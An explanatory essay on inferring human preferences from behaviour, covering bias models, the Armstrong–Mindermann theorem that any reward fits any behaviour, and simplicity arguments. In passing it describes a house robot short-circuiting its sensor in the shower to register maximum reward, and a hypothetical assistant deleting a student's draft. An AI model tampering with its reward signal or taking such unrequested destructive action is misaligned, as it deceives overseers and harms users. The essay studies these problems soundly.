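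Suppose a donut shop worth 6 is five steps away and a vegetarian café worth 10 is two steps beyond it, again with k = 1. At the start, the donuts count as 6/6 = 1 and the café as 10/8 = 1.25, so a naive person sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count as 6 and the café as 10/3, or about 3.3, so the naive person goes in. A sophisticated person foresees this. If an eight-step route to the café avoids the donut shop, the sophisticated person takes it, because the café then counts as 10/9, or about 1.1, which is still more than the donuts' 1.

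Foreseeing one's own lapses in self-control doesn't always help. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that naive people put off unpleasant tasks and that sophisticated people, who foresee their lapses, delay less. But sophisticated people indulge in pleasures even sooner than naive people do, because they know they will give in tomorrow anyway and so see less point in holding out today.

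Accounting for false beliefs requires a different change to the model. The person is given a probability distribution over states of the world, updates it by Bayes' theorem from observations, and plans according to it instead of the truth. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café, not knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes that people know all the facts would infer that this person likes walking. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting their passwords. An algorithm might infer that this person wants to reset them. This error is harder to fix, because a model of someone who reasons correctly from limited information doesn't account for forgetting.

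### Nine days of procrastination

In 2017 Steinhardt and Evans gave an example of how much the choice of model can matter. A woman has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, for an immediate reward of −1, or waits, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. She waits until the last day and then does the task. An observer tries to infer R from her daily choices alone.

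A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day if R were clearly above 1, and otherwise would never do it. A noisily rational person who wants the task done gains nothing by waiting, so each day before the deadline she waits with probability at most one half. The probability that she waits six days in a row is then at most 1 in 64, whereas someone who doesn't care about the task would wait almost every time. After six days of waiting, an observer who assumes noisy rationality is therefore very confident that R is below 1. When she finishes on the last day, the observer can explain the whole sequence only by concluding that her choices are very noisy. Such choices carry little information about R, so the observer's estimate returns to roughly where it began.

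Steinhardt and Evans compared this with a model in which the person may be noisily rational or a hyperbolic discounter, and the observer infers the degree of discounting along with R. This observer never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

Suppose R is 2.2 and arrives the day after she works, k is 1, and the penalty for delay is small enough to ignore. Doing the task today is worth −1 + 2.2/2 = 0.10 to her, and doing it tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.2/3 = 0.23, so she puts it off, fully expecting to do it tomorrow. The next day the calculation is the same, and she puts it off again. On the ninth day she can't delay any longer, and she works because 0.10 is better than nothing. The model reproduces her observed behavior exactly without any noise, even though the finished task is worth more than twice the effort to her.

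On the seventh morning, an assistant that assumed noisy rationality would have reason to take the task off her calendar, while one that allowed for discounting might remind her of it. Up to that point, the richer model helps by avoiding unwarranted certainty that she doesn't care. It doesn't prove that she does, because an indifferent person would also have waited six days.

### Checking the model against people's judgement

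Evans and colleagues jointly inferred a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type (time-consistent, naive or sophisticated). They wrote each kind of person as a short computer program that plans by calling itself to predict later choices, which makes it easy to add a new bias. They checked the results against the judgements of ordinary people, assuming that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations.

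Their experiments used maps with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. In one episode, a walker heads for the café but turns off into a donut shop on the way, although an identical branch was closer to the starting point. In another, the walker reaches the café by a long route that avoids the donut shop. The researchers told 120 people that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to the explanations that the walker had given in to temptation in the first episode and had avoided it in the second.

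The researchers then removed the background information, closed the noodle shop in the second episode, and asked 31 people to explain the first episode and 40 to explain the second in their own words. For each episode, the model's three best explanations were also the participants' top three. Both rankings put false beliefs (perhaps the walker didn't know about the closer donut shop) and simple preferences (perhaps the walker liked the other one better) above temptation. Temptation scores lower because it explains the behaviour only for a narrow range of preferences. In the illustration above, a naive person sets off for the café and then abandons it only if the café is worth between 8 and 18.

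In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone visit the donut shop twice and the café once, by the long route. The model assigned a 59% probability to the walker preferring the café, and 54% of the participants also thought the walker preferred it. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Because the participants were almost evenly split, the result is mainly evidence that people don't simply count visits, which would favour donuts two to one. The participants could also be wrong even when the model agrees with them, and Evans and colleagues named finding a better standard of comparison as a priority for later work.

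### Biased behaviour can reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a bias can make a person's behaviour more informative about what she wants, provided the bias is modelled correctly. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge between two cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges in the same way however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she tries to overtake by leaving the road. An observer can therefore infer how heavily the reward function weights speed only from the short-sighted driver's behaviour.

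Mutual information measures how much an observer can learn in this way:

I(R; π) = H(R) − H(R | π)

H(R) is the observer's uncertainty about the reward before seeing the policy, and H(R | π) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is zero if every candidate reward leads to the same policy, and if each leads to a different policy, the observer can identify the reward exactly. Chan and colleagues proved that in some decision problems a rational person's policy reveals nothing about the reward, while a suitably irrational person's policy identifies it exactly. They proved the same for noisy rationality, for the reason shown in the example of cake, fruit and gravel.

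The driving simulation had four candidate reward functions, so if all are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is ln 4, or about 1.39. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced it by only 0.004. A driver who planned five steps ahead reduced it by 0.56, and one who planned three steps ahead by 0.70, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question would. Chan and colleagues also tested a wider set of biases in small, randomly generated decision problems. With enough data, at least one setting of every bias except loss aversion revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did.

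This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When the observer assumed noisy rationality but the simulated person had some other bias, the observer's inferences could be less accurate than its prior. For example, a short-sighted person might take a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumes noisy rationality would conclude that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

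In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Mistaking a fixed horizon for a steep discount rate, or the reverse, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. However, Chan and colleagues caution that an observer needs a precise model to learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour.

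All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because testing the method on real people would require knowing what they wanted. If the researchers inferred that with a mistaken human model, the test could confirm the mistake.

### Limited attention

A newer line of work tries to explain biases as the result of limited mental resources. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who notices only some of the objects on the road and plans as if the others weren't there. The value of attending to a set of objects C is

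value(C) = V(s, π_C) − |C|

where π_C is the best policy for a road containing only those objects, V is how well that policy does on the real road, and |C| is the number of objects, which stands for mental effort. The driver picks a set with probability proportional to exp(value(C) + H(C)), where H represents habits of attention. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for example, might tend to overlook ice.

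In the paper's grid world, the driver receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 10 for hitting a traffic cone and a penalty of 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice itself carries no penalty, but a car that drives onto it slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice crosses one patch and avoids another, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

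Banerjee and colleagues then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behaviour as a liking for ice. They gave the algorithm the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discount rate. The fitted policy was much noisier than the real driver's and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also mostly crossed one of two icy patches between cones, whereas the real driver had crossed both about equally often. Unlike in the cake example, where a wrong model fitted the behaviour perfectly, the poor fit here would warn an observer that something was wrong, at least if the observer considered only these kinds of reward.

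The researchers could recover simulated drivers' habits from their behaviour, including from about twelve minutes of driving per driver in a simulator built on recorded traffic. Habits with less serious consequences were easier to recover. A tendency to overlook parked cars had little effect on behaviour, because a crash was bad enough that drivers attended to the cars anyway. In all these experiments, however, the researchers already knew the reward and inferred only the bias. They leave inferring both together, and testing on human drivers, to later work.

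*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence on joint inference, though its subjects are AI systems. It compares ways to model the decisions of language models whose intended preferences are known. A model that fitted preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than a model that fitted only one.

The same concern applies to RLHF. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for making β depend on the particular response, rather than using a single β for all of an evaluator's verdicts or for all verdicts in a situation that invites bias. Lowering β for the whole situation also discounts the verdicts of people who resisted the bias, which may be the most informative, as choosing fruit was in the cake example.

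### People who are still learning what they like

The models discussed so far assume that people already know their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers. An observer who treats the early choices as settled preferences will misjudge what that person likes.

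They analyse two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, which may choose in any way as long as its average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who assumes that this learner's last choice is its favourite will do almost as well as the learner, but no method can guarantee more than that. For example, someone who watches only thrillers might like nothing else or might like every genre equally, and has no regrets in either case.

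The other kind of learner is noisily rational about their current estimate of each option, and these estimates approach the truth over time. The observer can recover the strength of every preference from how often the learner chooses each option in the long run, using the same calculation as for cake and fruit. Early experiments distort these frequencies, but the distortion fades as choices accumulate.

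These guarantees assume that the learner eventually discovers what they like. *Preference Discovery*, which combines an economic theory with an experiment, gives reasons to doubt this. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people may never try goods that are expensive or rare, or that they expect to dislike. Their choices stabilise, but not necessarily on what they would like best. A viewer who wrongly expects to hate thrillers may never watch one, and an observer who waits for the viewer's choices to stabilise will record a dislike that the viewer has never tested.

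### The student who missed the deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep working on it and still misses the deadline. The natural explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. But an observer that accounts for hyperbolic discounting and not the planning fallacy might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A helpful assistant would urge an earlier start if it thought the student had misjudged the time, but might delete the draft so that the student could write it again if it thought the student enjoyed the late nights.

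Adding both biases to the list doesn't settle which one applies. Worse, every entry already assumes something about what people want. Chan and colleagues note that their loss-averse person behaves exactly like a rational person with a different reward function in which losses really are that bad. Someone who refuses the coin flip may be making a mistake, or may reasonably care about avoiding the misery of losing. Classifying the refusal as a bias assumes that the misery doesn't count, which no record of refused bets could show. The economist Vincent Crawford makes a similar point in *Procrastination Talk* (2014), describing present bias and procrastination as biases only relative to the standard rational model, which assumes a constant discount rate.

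A familiar pattern of behaviour also doesn't identify its cause. In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson consider people who are perfectly patient but forecast the future imprecisely. Because they trust their forecasts less the further ahead they look, they can behave exactly as if they discounted hyperbolically. An observer who blamed impatience would offer them ways to bind themselves to a plan, but they need better information. In *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, Chebolu and Dayan (2024) found the same difficulty with real behaviour. According to the Max Planck Society's *The science of procrastination*, Chebolu's simulations of students in New York produced several possible explanations for each pattern of delay, including uncertainty about how long the work would take or whether it was worth doing.

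So a psychologist who supplies the list of biases has already used their own judgement to interpret behaviour. This is one form of the circularity objection, which applies to every human model. Shah and colleagues add that people may have biases that nobody has listed, which led them to try learning biases from data.

### Experiments with known stakes

Defenders of bias models reply that some of these judgements have independent support. When people are paid for points in an experiment, or play a game they clearly want to win, there is little doubt about their goal, so their poor choices reveal something about how they plan. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) models people as having a limited amount of computation for each decision. Across route-finding, conversation and human chess, this model did as well as noisy rationality or better,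 and the inferred limits correlated with measures such as players' skill. The correlation with skill suggests that the limits describe a real feature of the players and don't merely improve the model's fit.

Discounting also has some support of this kind. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, found that people who discount future rewards more steeply put off a real long-term task for longer. People's answers to questions about money show that impatience falls as the delay grows. Lecture notes titled *Behavioural Economics* report that, to give up $15 today, people typically ask for $20 in a month or $100 in ten years. The first implies an interest rate of about 345% a year, and the second about 19%.

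The direction of this bias is better established than its formula. The hyperbolic formula needs a k of 4 per year to fit the one-month answer but about 0.57 to fit the ten-year answer. According to the notes, people who can freely borrow and save should also be guided by market interest rates, in which case their answers don't measure how impatient they are.

Evidence from settings where the stakes are known supports some of the listed biases better than others. False beliefs are the easiest to establish, since an observer can check when the café closed without first working out what the walker wanted. Experiments can also show that a chess player looks only a few moves ahead. For loss aversion, experiments can show that people turn down favourable bets, but not whether the dread of losing is one of the things those people care about. Even a well-measured bias may not carry over to a new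 setting. Shah and colleagues think it likely that people have different biases in different tasks, so a student who underestimates how long paid puzzles will take might do so less, or not at all, when writing a paper.

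## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Experiments with known stakes cover only a small part of what people do, and even a very long record of ordinary behaviour may not settle the rest. In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a problem in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The machine must find a rough but reasonable account of what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem because it leaves out the practical difficulties, but he thought it was still wide open.

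The table would show that the smoker from the last section smokes every day and has told a friend that they wish they could stop, but not which of these is the mistake.

Christiano pointed out that a model used to infer a person's goals can't be judged by its accuracy, as most machine learning models can, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of their errors to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard. He accepted that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving, where people are roughly rational. He doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company, and he expected a full account of human error to be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

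### Any reward fits any behaviour

Christiano gave reasons for pessimism but no proof. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) gave a proof in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner is their name for the human model, and it contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. As in Christiano's problem, the observer already knows π completely.

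Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half of the theorem, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so p(R) = π. This is the habit model from the cake example, applied to a whole life. The second half is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function, which is true almost by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could never produce it.

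Watching someone in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity that remains under a correct human model, but it does not help when the model is unknown. A new environment adds entries to the policy, and a planner that returns the enlarged policy whatever the reward still fits every reward. Economists usually study a narrower problem than Armstrong and Mindermann do, because they assume that people choose by the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust explain that even with this assumption, an observer can recover only differences between Q-values, which do not determine the person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate together.

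*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error rate that this kind of ambiguity causes. Suppose two worlds would produce the same archive of behaviour but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only the archive must behave identically in both, so its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 1. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the archive grows. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes such a pair, with a biased user in one world and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment in the other.

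### A case small enough to count

Suppose a person can take action a or b, and there are two candidate rewards, one under which a is better and one under which b is better. A planner specifies what the person does under each reward, so only four planners are possible.

| Planner | Choice if a is better | Choice if b is better | Rewards that fit a choice of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action | a | b | a is better |
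| Picks the worse action | b | a | b is better |
| Always picks a | a | a | both |
| Always picks b | b | b | neither |

Four planners and two rewards make eight pairs. The person's choice of a rules out four of them and leaves two for each reward. If all eight pairs were equally likely at first, each reward still has a probability of 50%. A hundred more choices of a would not change this, because all four remaining pairs predict a every time.

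Now suppose the observer thinks that people are usually competent, and gives probability 0.7 to the planner that picks the better action and 0.1 to each of the others. Armstrong and Mindermann write the likelihood of a policy as a sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

If a is better, the person picks a with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. If b is better, they pick a with probability 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. For an observer who starts from even odds, seeing the person pick a raises the probability of the reward that favours a to 0.8. An observer who instead gave probability 0.7 to the planner that picks the worse action would put 0.8 on the reward that favours b after seeing the same choice.

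The observer's conclusion came entirely from the prior on planners, which the choice did not test. After seeing the choice, the observer still gives the competent planner a probability of exactly 0.7. The choice ruled out only the planner that always picks b, and that planner's probability of 0.1 has moved to the one that always picks a.

The same thing happens with any finite number of rewards and policies. If there are N possible policies and every conceivable planner is equally likely, then for each reward exactly one planner in N leads to the observed policy. The likelihood is therefore the same for all rewards, and observing the policy doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann say that the likelihood is undefined without P(p), the prior over planners, and they compare this gap to the one David Hume described between "is" and "ought".

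### How much a machine could lose

A machine that cannot learn the reward also cannot find a policy that does tolerably well whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* concerns agents that receive a possibly false reward signal. In one of its examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers the maximum reward. If the shower reward is false, the robot should do something else, such as bake cakes. But if any reward can be false, the false one may be the reward for cakes instead.

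Regret is again the shortfall from the best available behaviour, this time the machine's. By the theorem, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the greatest regret any policy could have. To prove this, take a reward R and its reverse −R. Observation can exclude neither, because every reward is compatible with what the person does. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns any policy can get under R, and let G be the return of the machine's policy under R. The machine's regret under R is M − G. Under −R, the best possible return is −m and the machine gets −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the theorem.

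Suppose a machine serves one of two desserts on each of ten afternoons, and the person gets a reward of 1 for the dessert they like and 0 for the other. If the machine always serves cake, it loses either nothing or 10, depending on which dessert the person likes. If it serves each dessert five times, it loses 5 in both cases, and no plan guarantees a smaller loss. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, where the best cautious policy alternates between them. It also proves a version of the theorem for any set of candidate rewards that is varied enough.

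Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, but their proof gives half the maximum. The result also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how much a machine would lose with the people it actually serves. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since the observed reward has no connection to the true one when corruption is unlimited. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 NeurIPS paper thought that extending this theorem to preferences had taken little work, and urged them to give more space to their argument about simplicity.

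### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. An observer might choose among planner-reward pairs in the same way. Occam's razor would seem to rule out, for example, a planner that maps every reward to the same enormous table of behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They give three degenerate pairs that fit the person's policy perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants. The last row of the table shows a different kind of pair, which they build by reversing the signs in a sensible one.

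| Pair | Planner | Reward | What a machine that maximised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person does |
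| (−p, −R) | The sensible planner, pointed the other way | The sensible reward with its sign reversed | Whatever the person would like least |

The degenerate pairs are simple relative to the alternatives because each consists of the policy and a small wrapper. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, and the code to do this might take 50 bits. No compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because it would then give a shorter program for the policy. Turning the policy into any of the degenerate pairs might also take only 50 bits of code, so each needs at most 1,000,050 bits, which is within 100 bits of the simplest possible compatible pair.

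The general version replaces the 100 bits with a constant c. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if conversions of this kind never add more than c bits. They prove that in such a language the complexity of each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum.

They also proved that the pair (−p, −R) is within c of (p, R) in complexity. They define the planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π and the two reversals cancel. For example, the sensible explanation of someone looking both ways before crossing the road is that they want to stay alive and are fairly good at it. But the same actions also fit someone who wants to be run over and consistently fails to bring that about. A program that picks the lowest-scoring action does not need to be longer than one that picks the highest, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

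In physics, it does no harm if two theories make identical predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts, and an engineer could use either. The choice between planner-reward pairs with identical predictions does matter, because a machine that serves the person acts on the reward and discards the planner. A commenter on that essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. On one account, they would rather drink less coffee but can't manage it. On another, they want heroin, as their behaviour after trying it would confirm, and abstaining is the mistake. With a suitable planner, each account fits everything they do.

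### What remains a conjecture

The argument so far shows that bad explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex. They doubt that anyone could currently prove this formally, because a formal definition of "sensible" would come close to solving the problem.

Part of the argument is that human error is complicated. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's errors has to specify how strong this effect is for that person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. With a sensible pair of human model and reward function, one could calculate how far the person falls short of the best available behaviour in each state. For the degenerate pairs, this calculation gives the same number in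 every state.

On its own, this shows only that a sensible pair is complex. The policy is complex too, since it already contains every response to chocolate and wine, and the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that anyone who divides behaviour into goals and errors adds information of their own. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices violate standard decision theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals without finding one, which they call indicative but not a proof.

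These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but the sensible pair might still be the shortest way to describe the policy. A list of what a woman wants and how she goes wrong might be close to the shortest description of a million of her choices, much as a law of motion and a set of starting positions compress a million sightings of planets. The shortest description of a degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair, plus instructions for turning it into the degenerate one.

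The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. With the made-up numbers, if a sensible pair needs 1,001,000 bits, a degenerate one is at least 950 bits shorter, which favours it by odds of at least 2⁹⁵⁰ to 1. If the sensible pair is the shortest of all, it is shorter than the degenerate ones by up to 100 bits, and odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 are also overwhelming. A pair can therefore be within c bits of the minimum and still be extremely improbable, unless c is very small. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked for more on simplicity made a related complaint about an earlier draft, that the constant might be large and that the number of pairs counted as "simplest" grew exponentially with it. The reviewer also found a key assumption about complexity unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' defence of it.

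Even if the conjecture is false, the sign-reversed pair remains possible, so an observer who used Occam's razor to rule out the degenerate pairs would still have to decide whether the pedestrian wants to live.

### Which language counts as reasonable

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claims fail in some languages. For example, a language could encode the sensible pair as the single character "0" and make every other pair extremely long. The complexities assigned by any two languages differ by at most a constant, but the choice of languages can make that constant arbitrarily large, and there is no settled account of which languages are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the conversions they need, such as reversing a sign or searching a list for its highest entry, are short in any ordinary language.

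People may resemble the exceptional language. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong notes that "Thor is angry" seems to people like a simple explanation of lightning, though an angry mind is far more complicated than electromagnetism. People have evolved the ability to model other minds, so explaining things by motives takes them almost no effort. A sensible account of the smoker feels simple to another human for the same reason, but a machine without that ability would have to spell all of it out.

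A different measure of simplicity might give better results. For example, it could also count running time, since the greedy planner p_g has to consult the whole policy once for each available action. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the pair with zero reward runs as fast as the policy, and they sketch a proof that the other two can be made nearly as fast if planners may read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would admit hybrids that use one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

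These replies do not prove that every preference for simplicity fails. In a note on an essay by Armstrong about the same result, Rohin Shah observes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the techniques that machine-learning engineers use to keep models simple. He thinks the proof suggests that regularisation would fail too.

### Planners no human could have

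The theorem counts any function from rewards to policies as a planner. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, stated the condition explicitly in its summary. Learning a unique planner-reward pair is impossible if the person might have any values or biases. Nobody believes that real people could have just any values or biases, so perhaps a few obvious restrictions on them would be enough to identify the pair.

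Readers of Armstrong's essay proposed several requirements, including that the planner should do much better than chance at getting what the reward favours and should be quick to compute. One reader gave the example of someone picking up a knife in the kitchen and using it to make a sandwich. Under the reversed account, this person wanted to stab themselves, and under the zero-reward account, they had no preference either way, so a single episode seems enough to reject both.

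Behaviour is enough to infer goals only with the added premise that people mostly don't do what they least want. In the eight-pair example, that premise removes the planner that picks the worse action. If the other three planners are equally likely, a choice of a raises the probability of the reward that favours a from 1/2 to 2/3. Armstrong agreed that such premises help and that any particular bad pair is easy to rule out. But he replied that countless other bad pairs are simpler than the right one, so an observer who keeps adding premises ends up specifying the right answer by hand, with no way to know when there are enough premises. His critic thought that each premise removes a large share of the bad pairs and that a modest number might be enough. Neither had a count of the premises needed. The temptation model from the cake example suggests that it would take more than a couple. A tempted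 person does much better than chance in most of life, and their choice is quick to compute, but an observer who assumes both can still be wrong about whether the person prefers cake or fruit.

Another NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about people without running any experiments on them, and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The second complaint holds if the aim is only to imitate behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems, but they dispute the further claim that the fitted reward is what the person wants.

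### People as more than a policy

The mathematics treats a person as a table of responses, but activity inside a real person's brain might show what they want. An appendix to the paper considers this possibility using a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings and has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to him, hope to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

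The two cases would differ inside Alice's head. In one, her procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while in the other it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the procedure could tell the cases apart. But Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the parts of the procedure mean what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain are not labelled.

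Armstrong's essay describes a simpler agent whose goal is unclear even though its workings are fully known. The agent presses one button repeatedly. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and pressing the switch again changes it back. The agent may like the first button, which would make the switch a sort of coercive brain surgery. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or it may always like whichever button it is pressing, and the switch changes its tastes. There is nothing more to learn about the agent, so any choice among these interpretations comes from the observer.

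A reader called Veedrac, quoted in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, objects that people are physical creatures, not arbitrary programs. A temperature scale could give hotter things lower numbers, but this would not show that heat is a matter of opinion. Similarly, a formula with its signs reversed doesn't show that an actual human is equally well described as competently pursuing happiness or incompetently pursuing misery. A comment on *Is my result wrong*, another of Armstrong's essays, argues by parody that the same proof would show that computers have no files, since the physics of a hard disk doesn't single out one way of reading it.

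The parody is fair against anyone who takes the theorem to show that people want nothing. It is less effective against the theorem's actual result, because people find files on a disk by using a convention about what a file is, and the disk's responses don't include that convention. Armstrong answers Veedrac that preferences are an interpretation and not a fact about the world, which is a much stronger claim than anything he and Mindermann proved. Their proof needs only the weaker claim that whatever separates goals from errors lies outside the policy.

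People do work out what others want, and the others often confirm it. In *Is my result wrong*, Armstrong explains this by a shared faculty of empathy. Two observers reach similar conclusions about a third person, and that person reaches similar conclusions about themselves, because all three interpret behaviour in nearly the same way. On this explanation, they infer preferences from behaviour with the help of assumptions built into that faculty, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Armstrong expects the agreement to weaken across cultures and to break down for minds very unlike human ones.

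Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, points out that what people write about their wants is behaviour too, so reading it would not by itself give a machine the same assumptions. A machine that takes everyone to be perfectly rational would treat a psychology paper about bias as something a rational person chose to write, perhaps for advantage, like a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. Before using it as evidence about what people value, a human reader asks whether Herodotus really wrote it, what he had lived through and whether he was exaggerating. Those questions draw on an understanding of beliefs, wants and biases that the reader already has. Armstrong thinks that a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough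 to make the rest of what people have written usable. He also describes a pessimistic case in which some biases, such as anchoring, are so similar in structure to tastes that no short list of examples would separate the two.

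## The circularity objection and whether the circle is vicious

Anchoring is one of the best-documented biases, but calling it a bias already assumes something about what people want. Armstrong's 2017 essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* asks what justifies treating it as a bias rather than an odd kind of reward. The obvious answer is that nobody really wants to pay more for chocolate because their social security number ends in high digits. An observer who gives this answer has used a judgement about what people want to choose the human model, and will then use that model to infer what people want.

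The circularity objection makes the same complaint about every human model:

1. An action constrains the reward only relative to a human model.
2. For learning what a person wants, a human model is good only if it sorts that person's goals from their errors correctly.
3. Nobody can tell whether it has done so without already knowing the reward.
4. Accurate prediction cannot settle the matter, because rival planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour.
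5. So behaviour cannot justify the choice of model, or the reward inferred with it.

This circular reasoning can easily look like evidence. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the cake-buyer prefers cake, and her choosing it nine times in ten then seems to confirm that she is roughly rational. An observer who assumes temptation concludes that she prefers fruit, and the same choices seem to confirm that she is easily tempted. Both observers calculated her success rate from a reward they had inferred using their own model. Aluma Dembo describes a milder version of this problem in economics, where methods for estimating preferences from error-prone choices rely on extra assumptions about those same preferences.

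Underdetermination, where several theories fit all the data, is only the fourth premise, and it can occur without a circle. If an observer knows that someone is noisily rational and knows β, potential shaping still leaves the reward partly open, but the observer knows how much weight to give each choice. The circularity objection adds that the weight of the evidence depends on what is in dispute. For example, a choice of fruit is much stronger evidence if cake tempts the woman than if it doesn't. Two people with the same observations can therefore disagree about which ones matter. If only one pair fitted the behaviour, the circle would do no harm, because prediction would identify that pair.

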